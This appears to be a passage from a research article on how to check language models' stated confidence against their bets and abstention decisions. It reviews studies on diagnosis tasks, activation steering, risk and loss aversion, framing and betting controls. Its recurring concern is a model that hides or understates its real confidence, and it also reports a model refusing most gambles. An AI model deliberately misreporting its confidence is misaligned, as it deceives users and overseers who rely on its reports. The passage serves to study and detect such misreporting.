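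The converse proof constructs an agent from the data. Whenever both conditions hold, some utility function and some cost would lead an agent with the stated beliefs to behave as the model did. The conditions are fairly easy to meet, and Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that they do not rule out deliberate misreporting. A model that ignored its beliefs and decided by coin toss would also pass, because its decisions carry no information about the outcome and the average weight never falls. Decisions that clearly shift with stated confidence are therefore better evidence than decisions that merely avoid shifting the wrong way.

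A failure is harder to explain away, but it does not always mean the model has hidden knowledge. The proof requires that the agent's preferences depend only on its action and whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model diagnoses older patients more readily because it considers a missed illness worse at their age. If older patients are also ill more often, its decisions will help predict illness even though its stated probabilities omit nothing. Yamin and colleagues note that behaviour alone cannot distinguish such a preference from a belief, and choose to count it as a belief.

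### Results on four diagnosis tasks

Yamin and colleagues tested Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek R1, and GPT-5 with minimal and high reasoning. The models judged structural heart disease from hospital records, diabetes from a US health survey, and fever and colic in children from probability models built by a paediatric expert. Each task had 200 cases, and the models judged each case five times. They could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

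All 16 pairs of model and task failed the first condition in a statistical test, and recalibrating the stated probabilities did not change this. The average gains in prediction from adding the decision were as follows.

| Model | Average reduction in prediction error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1% to 24.3% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2% to 13.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | −4.8% to 15.1% |
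| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3% to 8.5% |

The invented model's 11% reduction would place it between Llama and the other models. For GPT-5 with high reasoning, the stated probability therefore contained most of the information in its decision.

The averages hide large differences between tasks. DeepSeek's decisions reduced the error by 22% for heart disease but by almost nothing for fever or diabetes, and they made the predictions slightly worse for colic. Only eight of the 16 pairs had a gain clearly above zero, four of them for heart disease. The size of the gains is a better guide than the number of failures, because GPT-5 with minimal reasoning failed the test on diabetes even though its decisions did not improve the predictions at all.

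Some of the smaller gains could also come from noise. When the models judged the same patient again, their stated probabilities typically varied by about 10 percentage points. A decision made in a separate conversation is a second noisy reading of the same belief, and two noisy readings usually predict better than one. So a model could fail the first condition even if it left nothing out of its stated probability. An experimenter could check for this by asking for the probability twice and seeing whether the second answer improves the prediction as much as the decision does.

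But noise is a poor explanation for the largest gain, about 30% for Llama on diabetes. Llama's stated probabilities varied by only 4 points on that task, the least of any pair. Its decisions seem to have used information that was not reflected in its stated probabilities.

Even a large gain does not show whether the model's stated confidence is too high or too low. In the middle row of the invented table, "50%" is too low for the patients the model diagnosed and too high for the others. The test can show that a stated probability is incomplete, but a model that fails it has not necessarily understated its confidence.

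The models did better on the second condition. In nine of the 16 pairs, decisions clearly shifted in a consistent direction as stated confidence rose. In six others, the data were compatible with either a steady shift or no shift. Only Llama on fever clearly violated the condition, and the violation was small. Even with the most favourable weights, which run from 0 to 1, the average fell by 0.011 between two neighbouring levels of confidence. The link between statements and decisions was weakest on diabetes, where no model clearly passed.

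Llama's stated probability also depended on how the experimenters asked for it. When they told the models that squared error would determine the score, which rewards honest reports, GPT-5's and DeepSeek's probabilities changed about as much as they did when the experimenters repeated the original question. Llama's changed by 22 points, more than twice its usual variation. So when Llama's decisions don't match its stated probability, that probability may be only one of several it would give.

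Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the stated probabilities obeyed the rule for expected evidence, one of the consistency checks described earlier. No model was consistently best, and models that did well on the decision tests did not reliably do well on this check. A model can evidently act on its stated probabilities even when they are inconsistent with one another.

### Does confidence cause the decision to abstain?

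Confidence and decisions might be linked because both depend on something else, such as how familiar a question looks. Kumaran and colleagues tested for a causal link by altering a model's internal activations. Their four-phase experiment, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, used 1,000 factual questions with four options each.

In the first phase, the models had to answer every question. The experimenters recorded each model's stated confidence and its log-probability confidence, which they rescaled to match its accuracy on other questions. In the second phase, the models saw the same questions with abstaining added as a fifth option. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one, and that it was better to be safe than sorry.

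GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions and answered 69% of the rest correctly, compared with 64% when it had to answer every question. It abstained less often when its log-probability confidence in the first phase was higher. Other possible influences, including how hard the question was and how easily a search could find relevant text, predicted its choices much less well.

Kumaran and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to these choices and defined a model's threshold as the confidence at which it abstained half the time. They estimated thresholds of about 77% for GPT-4o, 74% for DeepSeek and 38% for Gemma 3 27B. The prompt did not mention any payoffs, so the thresholds reflect how cautious each model was under that wording. GPT-4o's threshold is also uncertain, because the coefficients for the simplest version of the curve, which uses confidence alone, imply a value of 2.746/4.871, or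 about 56%.

The third phase used *activation steering*, a technique that adds a chosen pattern to a model's internal activations while it runs. The experimenters took 25 questions on which Gemma 3 27B was confident and 25 on which it was not, and calculated the average difference between its activations on the two sets. They then added or subtracted this difference while Gemma worked on other questions. Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of these questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

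This is good evidence that some internal state controls abstention, but that state may not be an estimate of whether the answer is right. The experimenters chose the two sets of questions by confidence, which they measured as the probability of Gemma's preferred answer minus the probability of abstaining. Gemma gave abstention an average probability of 12% on the confident questions and 27% on the others. The pattern they added therefore partly reflects how close Gemma was to abstaining, so adding it could reduce abstention even if the pattern had nothing to do with whether the answer was right.

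A statistical breakdown of the effect has the same weakness. It attributes 67% of the effect to probability moving from the abstain option to the real answers. But a model that picks its most probable option will abstain less when the abstain option loses probability, so this figure adds little to the finding that steering works.

### Why do models follow thresholds but ignore penalties?

In the fourth phase, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a given threshold, and otherwise to choose the fifth option, which was to seek advice. They varied the threshold from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. The models abstained more as the threshold rose. In RiskEval, by contrast, abstention hardly changed as the penalty for a wrong answer rose.

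A confidence threshold and a penalty for wrong answers can require the same decisions. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes this explicit by setting the payoffs from the threshold. At a threshold of 85%, a right answer earns 0.15, a wrong one loses 0.85 and abstaining earns zero. Dividing these payoffs by 0.15 gives one point for a right answer and a loss of about 5.7 for a wrong one, which is how the same bet would be written in RiskEval.

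A model given the threshold only has to compare it with its confidence, while a model given only the penalty must first infer that it needs a threshold and then calculate it. The arithmetic is probably not the main difficulty, because Wu and colleagues found that models declined bad gambles when there was no exam question to answer.

The threshold prompt also tells the model when to abstain, while a penalty only makes abstaining worthwhile. Developers train models to follow instructions, so the instruction may matter as much as not having to calculate the threshold. But in RiskEval, telling models to abstain if they weren't confident enough, without giving a number, had almost no effect.

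Differences in the models and prompts probably explain some of the contrast too. Kumaran and colleagues left Llama 3.1 70B out of their analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions in the second phase. Gemma largely ignored the threshold prompt that worked for GPT-4o, abstaining less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues then tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. With seven of the 20, Gemma abstained on no more than 80% of questions even at that threshold. The compliance with the threshold that they report therefore comes from models and wordings they chose partly for producing abstentions. A cleaner comparison would give one model the same questions twice, once with a four-point penalty for wrong answers and once with an instruction to abstain below 80% confidence.

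Models that respond to a threshold may still apply it badly. If GPT-4o's log-probability confidence is c per cent, the fitted curve gives it an even chance of abstaining when the threshold is

T = 1.80c − 97.6.

When GPT-4o was 80% confident, it stopped answering once the threshold reached about 46%. A model that followed the instruction exactly would switch at 80%, so an experimenter who took GPT-4o's switching point as its revealed confidence would get a figure 34 points too low. At the same confidence, Gemma switched at about 54% and DeepSeek at about 76%.

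DeepSeek's average was close to correct, but its individual choices were erratic. For an answer with 80% confidence, its fitted curve implies that it would abstain about 13% of the time at a threshold of zero, when it should always answer. At a threshold of 100%, it would still answer about 35% of the time. One decision from such a model is very weak evidence of its confidence, so an experimenter would need many.

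*The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger error. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model that can process images, judged which of two patches had more contrast and was right 92.2% of the time. It was then told to withdraw each answer unless it was at least 60% confident that the answer was right. It withdrew 87.7% of its answers, and 91.2% of the withdrawn answers were right.

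The answers Qwen kept were mostly those with the highest log-probability confidence, and 99.95% of them were right. Its choices therefore ranked its answers accurately but set the cutoff for keeping them far too high. Anyone who read each withdrawal as a sign of less than 60% confidence would badly misjudge what the model could do.

### A shared readiness to commit

Agreement between a model's stated confidence and its choices does not necessarily mean that both reflect what it knows. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran tested this by comparing how well stated confidence predicts a model's later choice with how well it predicts whether the model is right.

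Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence in a separate request that did not mention abstaining. Later it saw its answer again and decided whether to show it to a user or reply "I don't know". Kumaran scored the predictions by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the measure introduced earlier for separating right answers from wrong ones. For the later choice, AUROC is the chance that an answer the model showed has a higher rating than one it withheld. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

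Four models each answered two sets of questions without reasoning first. Their stated confidence predicted their later choices better than it predicted correctness, by a median of 0.13. For log-probability confidence, the median gap was only 0.018, so it predicted both about equally well. In four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2, the median gap for stated confidence was 0.16. The gap for stated confidence also persisted when Kumaran removed the advice to be careful from the prompt, a change that halved GPT-4o's abstentions on factual questions.

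A gap of this kind doesn't by itself show that anything is wrong with the stated confidence. A perfectly calibrated model could state 60% on half the questions and 80% on the other half, and withhold every answer it rates at 60%. Its ratings would predict its choices perfectly, for a score of 1. But 60% of the answers it withheld would be right and 20% of the answers it gave would be wrong, so the same ratings would score only 0.62 for predicting correctness, a gap of 0.38.

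Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that log-probability confidence could account for. Across the eight combinations of model and question set, the remainder still predicted the model's choices, with a median score of 0.64, but it predicted correctness no better than chance, with a median score of 0.49. Kumaran concludes that part of stated confidence concerns commitment and is independent of the truth.

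Another possible reading is that the model makes a single, imperfect estimate of its chance of being right and uses it for both its confidence rating and its choice. The errors in that estimate would then predict the choice but not correctness, like the remainder Kumaran found. The experiment cannot easily separate the two readings, but in both, stated confidence and choices share a component that has little to do with whether the answer is right.

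Internal activations provide similar evidence. Right after Gemma 4 31B answered, and before any mention of abstaining, a probe of its activations predicted whether it would later keep that answer or abstain, with a score of 0.94. (The 0.94 given earlier for this model is the probe's score; the model's stated confidence predicted the choice less well.) A similar probe for whether the answer was correct scored only about 0.66. At the end of the question, before Gemma answered, the score for predicting its choice was only 0.68, so much of the readiness to commit seems to form as the model produces its answer.

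The activation pattern that predicted commitment was almost unrelated to the one that predicted correctness. Kumaran also steered Gemma 4 along the part of the stated-confidence pattern that did not overlap with log-probability confidence. Steering towards low confidence made Gemma abstain more. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma abstained on only about 15% of questions without steering. Unlike the earlier steering experiment, this one used a pattern from confidence ratings that the model gave before it was told it could abstain, so it is better evidence that stated confidence and the decision to abstain have a common cause.

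If they do, agreement between a model's words and its choices is weak evidence that its answers are right. Suppose a model becomes ready to commit whenever a question mentions a famous person. It states 90% confidence on those questions and bets on its answers, but states 50% on all others and declines to bet. It is right 60% of the time on both kinds of question. Its words and choices agree perfectly. It also meets both of Yamin and colleagues' conditions, because its bets add nothing to its statements and become more common as its stated confidence rises. Yet neither its statements nor its bets help predict which answers are right.

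A model's choices can be more informative when they disagree with its stated confidence. Llama's diagnoses of diabetes helped to predict who was ill even after accounting for its stated probabilities. A shared readiness unrelated to the truth could not have produced this result. Agreement between the two is better evidence of knowledge if a separate measure that tracks correctness also supports it. For models that answer without reasoning, log-probability confidence is a reasonable candidate. In Kumaran's experiment, it scored 0.62 to 0.80 for correctness, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for confidence stated in words.

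The probability a model gives its answer doesn't work as well as a measure of confidence for reasoning models. Such a model has usually settled on an answer by the end of its reasoning, so it gives that answer a probability close to 100% whether or not the reasoning was sound. Kumaran tried to avoid this problem by measuring the probabilities near the end of the reasoning instead, but stated confidence still predicted correctness better in four of the seven comparisons. The most dependable check for these models is still to measure how often they are right on questions with known answers.

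## How do risk attitudes, stakes and wording distort the test?

Psychologists ran into these problems with people first. In 2007 Persaud, McLeod and Cowey proposed using bets to measure whether people are aware of what they know. One of their subjects, G.Y., had blindsight, in which brain damage removes the experience of seeing but leaves some ability to respond to what is there. According to Scientific American's *Betting on Consciousness*, he detected a faint pattern correctly in 70% of trials while insisting he was guessing. He bet high on only 48% of his correct choices, but did bet high when he consciously saw the pattern, so his bets seemed to follow what he believed he had seen.

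In these experiments, people win their stake if they are right and lose it if they are wrong. The expected gain from staking w with a chance p of being right is w(2p − 1), which grows with w whenever p is above 0.5. Someone with any confidence at all should therefore choose the larger stake, and a small stake seems to show that they have none. *Consciousness Under the Spotlight*, a review of such measures, reports supporters' claims that people find bets more natural than rating scales and that wanting to make money should discourage them from withholding what they know.

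The trouble is that people usually mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. If losses count λ times as much as gains, the stake is worth w(p − λ(1 − p)), and the larger stake is better only when

p > λ / (1 + λ).

Fleming and Dolan (2010), in *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering*, estimated an average λ of 2.74 for 13 people. In this simple version of their model, that puts the threshold for choosing the larger stake at 73%. Someone who knew they were right 70% of the time would therefore choose the smaller stake every time, so G.Y.'s low bets could reflect either caution or ignorance.

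Fleming and Dolan's subjects judged whether a briefly flashed string of letters was a word, then bet either 50p or a larger sum. As the larger sum rose from £1 to £10, they became more cautious and chose it less often after correct answers, although they recognised the words just as well. For the strings hardest to see, their bets also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where zero means no separation, the score fell from 0.91 with a £1 bet to 0.50 with a £10 bet.

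Dienes and Seth (2009), in *Gambling on the unconscious*, compared three ways for students to show confidence. The students memorised letter strings that followed hidden rules, then judged whether new strings followed the same rules. One group said whether they were guessing or sure to some degree, and another staked one or two sweets on each judgement. The third group used what Dienes and Seth call *no-loss gambling*. They chose whether to try to win a sweet with their judgement of the string or by picking the winning card from a shuffled pair, and they lost nothing if they failed.

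Students who staked sweets showed low confidence on 63% of their judgements, compared with 46% for those who described their confidence in words and 28% for those who could choose the card. In the staking group, more risk-averse students also showed less awareness of what they knew. Risk aversion had no detectable effect in the other two groups. The card method, called no-loss gambling, is one row of a matching lottery: students either bet on their own judgement or take a 50% chance of the same prize. This removes the fear of losing, but the gap between 46% and 28% suggests that something else may have drawn students towards betting on their own judgement.

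### How do models gamble when they know the odds?

If the prompt gives the odds of a gamble, the model's choice depends on its attitude to risk, not on its beliefs about the world. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues at the research organisation Rethink Priorities used such gambles to compare models in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (2026). Each model chose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens of an invented currency and a sure amount of 5 to 15 tokens. It made each choice 50 times, and its certainty equivalent was the sure amount at which it switched from the gamble to the safe option.

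GPT-4.1 had a certainty equivalent of 7.57 tokens for a gamble worth 10 on average, compared with 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6's result counts as risk-neutral because the sure amounts were whole numbers, so a model that gambles when the alternative is a sure 9 tokens but takes a sure 10 has a switching point of about 9.5.

An experimenter who priced a bet on a claim in this way and assumed risk neutrality would underestimate GPT-4.1's confidence. If GPT-4.1 were 50% sure of the claim, it would value a 20-token ticket at 7.57 tokens and appear to be 38% sure. If it honestly stated 50%, its signed gap would be −12 points. The earlier square-root example has the same error, but its risk attitude was assumed rather than measured. If GPT-4.1's utility is a power of the payoff, an exponent of about 0.71 fits its switching point, and a belief of 80% would look like 73%.

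A correction for one model does not carry over to related models. GPT-4.1 mini was slightly risk-seeking by this measure, at 10.02 tokens, while the later GPT-5.4 nano was more risk-averse than GPT-4.1, at 7.06 tokens. All three sizes of GPT-5.6 were within half a token of risk-neutral.

Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models are risk-neutral because they calculate the expected value and act on it. Early models moved towards neutrality when the prompt asked for reasoning or presented all the sure amounts together, both of which make the calculation easier. But in more realistic scenarios, difficulty with the calculation did not fully explain why models chose against the expected value. Most of the models examined stated an expected value in at least 93% of the replies in which they made such choices, and they rarely got it wrong. Older models more often followed the story instead of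 the expected value.

Claude Opus 5 is less consistent than the other recent models. When it repeated the same choices, its certainty equivalent had a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens, against 0.03 or less for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6. Reversing the order of the options moved Opus 5's certainty equivalent by 0.95 tokens but made no difference to the other three models. Showing the sure amounts together instead of separately moved it by 1.46 tokens, which on a 20-token ticket changes apparent confidence by about seven percentage points. Mikaelson and colleagues describe Opus 5 as "more stable" based on these figures, but the figures measure variation, so larger numbers mean less stability.

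Claude Opus 5.5 refused so many of the gambles that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of the main analysis. In some conditions where the tokens were its own, it refused every call, even when the tokens had no further use. In a scenario about how many decisions an AI system may make without human review, it refused 89% of the time when the prompt described the gamble first and 1% when the prompt described the safe option first. An experimenter who counted those refusals as declined bets would infer very different levels of confidence depending on which option came first.

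In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) found another departure from risk neutrality that matters when a bet is close. They had nine models choose between a gamble and a sure amount, with gains and losses of up to £12. Five, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, nearly always chose the option with the higher expected value. But when the two options had the same expected value, eight of the nine took the gamble on only 11% to 38% of trials.

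Neither choice is a mistake when the expected values are equal, so this may just be a rule for breaking ties. But ties are common in confidence experiments, because models tend to state round numbers and experimenters tend to choose round thresholds. A model that states exactly 80% confidence and declines the opening bet has not contradicted itself.

Marks and Vollberg also found little loss aversion. Their estimates of λ for the nine models ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with a standard human estimate of 2.25. If utility is otherwise linear, the opening bet is worth taking when p is above 4λ/(1 + 4λ). That threshold is 78% for the lowest model estimate, 86% for the highest and 90% for the standard human estimate. It is therefore much safer to assume that these models weigh gains and losses equally than to assume the same of people.

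A model's ratings of outcomes are not a reliable guide to how it bets. When models rated how each win or loss would feel in separate prompts, most rated gains more intensely than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash put large gains at the top of the scale and equally large losses only halfway to the bottom. When two of the models rated all the outcomes in one prompt, their ratings were almost proportional to the money. The preference for gains also largely disappeared in actual choices, so using the ratings as utilities in the betting formula would correct for an attitude that the models did not act on.

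### Larger payoffs and other people's money

Results at one size of stake may not hold at another. Mikaelson and colleagues repeated the experiment in dollars, with average payoffs from $10 to $10 million. The worse outcome was half the average and the better one was 1.5 times the average. If a model accepts a sure amount d% below the average, the price formula gives it a confidence of (50 − d)%, although the prompt states that the chance is 50%.

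| Model | Discount at $10 | Apparent confidence | Discount at $10 million | Apparent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 50% | about 8% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | 45% | about 15% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | 45% | about 15% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 10% | 40% | about 24% | 26% |

Raising the stakes could therefore make an honest statement of confidence look exaggerated, or hide a real understatement. Two other models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of neutrality at every level. Mikaelson and colleagues do not know why the stronger models became more cautious. The models may be reproducing people's caution with large sums, or developers may have trained them to take more care when more is at stake.

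The unit of payment also mattered. Claude Sonnet 5 was risk-neutral when it gambled for tokens but discounted even a $10 gamble by 10%, so an experimenter who pays in points cannot assume that a risk attitude measured in dollars still applies. A matching lottery avoids both difficulties.

Some models also became more cautious when the prompt told them to choose for a person. Kimi K3's certainty equivalent for the 20-token gamble was 9.60 when the tokens were its own and 7.76 when they belonged to a human. Dividing these values by 20 would imply 48% confidence in the first case and 39% in the second. Opus 5's certainty equivalent was 9.10 for itself, 7.98 for a human and 9.48 for another AI system. GPT-5.6 Sol's was 9.50 in all three cases. Chatbots normally answer for a user, and a bet "for the user" may suggest a different level of confidence than a bet "for you", even when the model's belief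 is the same.

### Distortions that survive a matching lottery

A matching lottery relies on the chooser caring only about the chance of winning. Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 that people often also care whether they know that chance. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) repeats his example of two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people do not mind which colour they bet on in either urn, which suggests that they give red a 50% chance in both. But many would rather bet on the urn whose contents they know. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) notes that a large experimental literature documents this behaviour, known as *ambiguity aversion*.

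In a matching lottery, the lottery has known odds and the bet on the claim has unknown odds. Suppose a model is 80% sure of a claim but avoids unknown odds strongly enough to accept a lottery with a 72% chance of winning instead of the bet. Its revealed confidence is 72%. If it honestly states 80%, the signed gap (revealed minus stated confidence) is −8 points. If it hedges by stating 72%, the gap is zero and the test does not detect the hedge.

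In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 4B, a small open model that reasons before it answers. The model chose between two gambles for the same prize, one with a known 50% chance of winning and one with an unknown chance. They describe its preference for known odds as nearly complete, although its choices closely followed expected value when all the odds were known.

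This does not show how strong the preference is. If a model also gives the unknown gamble a 50% chance, the two options are tied, and even a very slight preference could decide every choice. Marks and Vollberg's models also strongly favored one option in ties. To measure the distortion, an experimenter would have to lower the known chance below 50% and find where the model's choice switches. A switch at 49% would hardly matter, but a switch at 35% would make most revealed confidences from that model useless.

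An experimenter can also look for ambiguity aversion by running the matching lottery on a claim and on its negation. The two matching chances should add up to 100%. If the model above matches the claim at 72% and the negation at 15%, no single probability for the claim could produce the total of 87%. A total below 100% may mean that the model tends to choose the lottery over a bet on either the claim or its negation, however likely the claim is.

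People can also like betting on themselves, which works against ambiguity aversion (the dislike of unknown odds). Heath and Tversky (1991) had people answer questions and state their chance of being right, then choose between a bet on their answer and a lottery with that same chance. On topics they knew well, people chose to bet on their own answer more often. As *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* points out, they preferred unknown odds to known ones, so the wish to bet on themselves must have outweighed any ambiguity aversion.

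*Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* measured the size of this effect in an experiment. Some subjects chose between a bet on their performance and a random draw. Others chose between bets on their performance in two different tasks, so they were betting on themselves either way. Subjects offered the random draw reported beliefs about 7% higher than their real ones. At that rate, an honest statement of 80% would have a signed gap of about +6 points. The effect accounted for at least 27% of what the standard method would have recorded as overconfidence.

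This preference could also explain part of the difference between no-loss gambling and stated confidence in Dienes and Seth's experiment. They had students pick their own card so that both options involved an active choice, but picking a card blindly doesn't display any skill.

Checking a claim against its negation detects a preference for betting on one's own success less reliably than it detects ambiguity aversion. In a second experiment, people liked betting that they had done well and disliked betting that they had done badly. If a model likewise raises the matching chance for "my answer is right" and lowers it for "my answer is wrong", the two may still add up to roughly 100%. A better control is to copy the two-task design by letting the model choose between bets on two of its own answers, or to have it bet on an answer that the prompt attributes to someone else.

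### Gains, losses and the order of the options

The same bet can be worded as a possible gain or a possible loss. In the classic human experiments, people choose between saving 200 of 600 lives for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Most take the safe option. When the safe option is worded as "400 people will die", many choose the gamble instead, although the outcomes are the same.

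The opening bet has at least three equivalent wordings:

| Wording | Accept and right | Accept and wrong | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | gain 1 point | lose 4 points | no change |
| Gains only | receive 5 points | receive nothing | receive 4 points |
| Losses only | lose nothing | lose 5 points | lose 1 point |

The second version adds four points to every outcome of the first, and the third subtracts one. The threshold for accepting is 80% in all three. A model that responds to framing as people do would need more confidence to accept the gains version than the losses version, so its choices would imply different levels of confidence in the same answer. Framing may also partly explain the earlier finding that GPT-5 mini responded to a reward for abstaining, while models hardly responded to larger penalties for mistakes.

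Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, found that wording had a large effect on the choices of models from 2024 and 2025. They wrote four scenarios, about a disease, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire, and presented the same facts in each as either gains or losses. Every model chose the safe option less often when the wording emphasised losses. The difference ranged from 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning turned off, to 79 points for Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-4.1 chose the safe option every time in the gain versions and 38% of the time in the loss versions.

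The mirrored versions matter because the original set presented the disease and the fund only as gains, and the storm and the wildfire only as losses. A model that took more risks with property damage than with lives would therefore have appeared to respond to framing. Giving the models more detail about the options reduced the gap for most of them, though it remained large for GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick. Most of the added details counted against the gamble, so the gap may have shrunk partly because the safe option looked better.

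Reasoning may protect models from framing effects. Chandramouli and Gernand describe a comparison of 20 models by Ge and colleagues (2026), in which the conversational models responded to framing and the reasoning models did not. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, reports a result that seems to conflict with this. He gave five models, including OpenAI's reasoning model o3, a choice of tactics in the last two minutes of a championship game. The models chose the riskiest tactic 86% of the time when their team was behind and less than 1% of the time when the scores were level.

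But those two situations differ. In Payne's loss version the team was 15 points behind, and the safe tactic would only have stopped the deficit from growing by half a point. That would do little to help a coach who wants to win the title, so the bold choice may reflect the scenario rather than its wording. In another of Payne's scenarios, about changing careers, the models were instead more cautious when the story was about losses. The effects disappeared when he gave GPT-4o and o3 the same choices as bare mathematics.

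Wording may bring a model closer to choosing differently even when its choice stays the same. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, tested Jev, a model that gives each option a probability and selects the most probable one. In the standard framing problem, Jev chose the safe option in every gain version and in 97% of the loss versions, so its choices seemed almost unaffected by framing. But the loss wording raised the probability it gave to the risky option by an average of 34 percentage points.

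In an edited version of the problem, the loss wording lowered that probability by about 11 points, and Jev chose the safe option all 1,000 times. These probabilities describe a leaning towards an option, not a belief about whether a claim is true. They still show that a steady choice in one easy case is poor evidence that wording doesn't matter. A shift of 34 points could change the choice in a bet near the threshold.

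The order of the options also affected the choices. When asked to choose between eliminating one risk and reducing overall harm by a larger amount, Jev chose the larger reduction 99.6% of the time with one order and 65.6% with the other.

### What is a payoff worth to a model that never receives it?

In experiments on people, a bet is real if the experimenter pays out and hypothetical otherwise. Mikaelson and colleagues note that most people are considerably more cautious when real money is at stake. For a language model in a single conversation, the promise of a payoff is a sentence in the prompt, and any payment would come after the conversation had ended. Raising the stakes therefore also changes the wording of the prompt.

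In one example, Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3 4B whether it preferred to receive $20 or $30 and published its reasoning trace. The model wrote that an AI cannot receive money, raised the possibility that the question was a test, and concluded that "Indifferent" was the right response. It then answered "$30". A written trace may not show what produced an answer, but this one is hard to read as a report that the model wanted the larger sum. The model may have been predicting which answer the user expected.

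Mikaelson and colleagues gave the tokens consequences that might matter to a model. In some prompts, the final number of tokens determined how many extra processors the model would get for future tasks. In others, it determined how strongly someone would steer the model's future responses towards helpful behaviour. When the tokens belonged to a person, each was worth $10. All nine models except GPT-5.6 Sol responded to at least one of these consequences. In 18 of the 20 comparisons with a reliable effect, choices shifted towards the sure amount.

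This shows that the description of a prize affects choices, but not that the models wanted the prize or believed they would get it. A model that had learned from human writing that people are careful when something real is at stake would respond the same way. Mikaelson and colleagues leave the question open.

A model may also decline a gamble because it does not want more of what is on offer. Its choice then reveals nothing about the probability it assigns, as with the Zen monk's indifference. In the scenario about unsupervised decisions, Opus 5 could choose to have 14 out of every 100 decisions free of human review, or take a gamble between 80 and 10, which averages 45. It chose 14 and explained, "I don't value independent decision-making for its own sake." An experimenter who assumed that more autonomy was better would conclude that Opus 5 was extremely averse to risk or doubted the stated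 odds.

A bet can still be informative if the model chooses as if more points were better, whatever the reason. An experimenter can check this by offering a choice between 30 points and 20, or between a 70% and a 60% chance of the same prize. A model that does not reliably choose the better option fails the basic condition for a matching lottery, and its bets on claims are not worth interpreting.

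Even with people, bets don't always need real money to measure confidence. Dienes and Seth had students bet sweets and compared the results with an earlier experiment that used stakes of one or two pounds. Accuracy was 11 points higher on large bets than on small ones with sweets, and 8 points higher with money.

### Controls for a betting experiment

The most useful control is a second bet with the same payoffs but known odds. The model bets that a wheel will stop on green instead of that its answer is right, and the experimenter varies the chance of green until the model changes its decision. If the model starts accepting the wheel bet when green has a 70% chance, then accepting the opening bet on its own answer shows only that it is at least 70% sure. The model in the opening case stated 50%, so its smallest possible signed gap falls from 30 points to 20.

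This comparison controls for risk and loss aversion without measuring them, because both affect the two bets equally. It has to use chances near the threshold of interest. Mikaelson and colleagues tested only 50% gambles, and people treat very high and very low probabilities differently from those in the middle. The wheel also has to match the real bet in units, stakes and who benefits, and the experimenter must repeat the procedure for each model and version.

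A more general set of gambles with known odds may help little. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) simulated an experimenter who estimates a chooser's beliefs and utilities together from its choices. The experimenter learned little about either from choices under uncertainty, since a strong belief in a modest prize can produce the same choice as a weak belief in a valued one. Choices with known odds solve this problem in principle, but including some in a fixed total number of choices narrowed the uncertainty about utilities by less than 1%. The wheel method is less demanding because it only has to find one switching point under one set of payoffs.

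The wheel does not detect ambiguity aversion or a preference for betting on oneself, because these affect only the bet on the answer. Detecting them requires the checks that use negations, pairs of the model's own answers, or someone else's answer. The wheel would also miss a habit of answering exam questions whatever the payoffs. To separate this habit from the bet, the experimenter can have the model answer first and then decide whether to stake points on its answer.

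Every bet should appear in the gains, losses and mixed wordings, and with the options in both orders. If the switching point moves between versions, the bets give a range for the model's confidence, not a single number. The experimenter should report the results for each order as well as their average. Opus 5.5's refusal rates were 89% under one order and 1% under the other. The average of 45% makes the model look indecisive, although it behaved almost uniformly under each order. The experimenter should also count refusals separately from declined bets.

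Multiplying all the payoffs by 10 and by 1,000 shows whether the size of the stake matters, because a risk-neutral chooser's threshold would not change. Payoffs that put the threshold at 77% or 83% avoid ties with a stated confidence of 80%. The gambles should also be new, because good choices on a textbook gamble may show only that the model saw it in training. Jev answered a famous probability problem correctly in all 500 trials and an adapted version wrongly in all 500.

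## Can a bet expose a model that understates its confidence?

A model that states 50% confidence but bets as if it were 85% sure has a signed gap (revealed minus stated confidence) of 35 percentage points. Hedging could produce this gap, but so could a habit of answering or a tendency to take risks or avoid abstaining. The gap alone is therefore not enough evidence that the model has a hidden belief.

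### What should a hidden belief look like?

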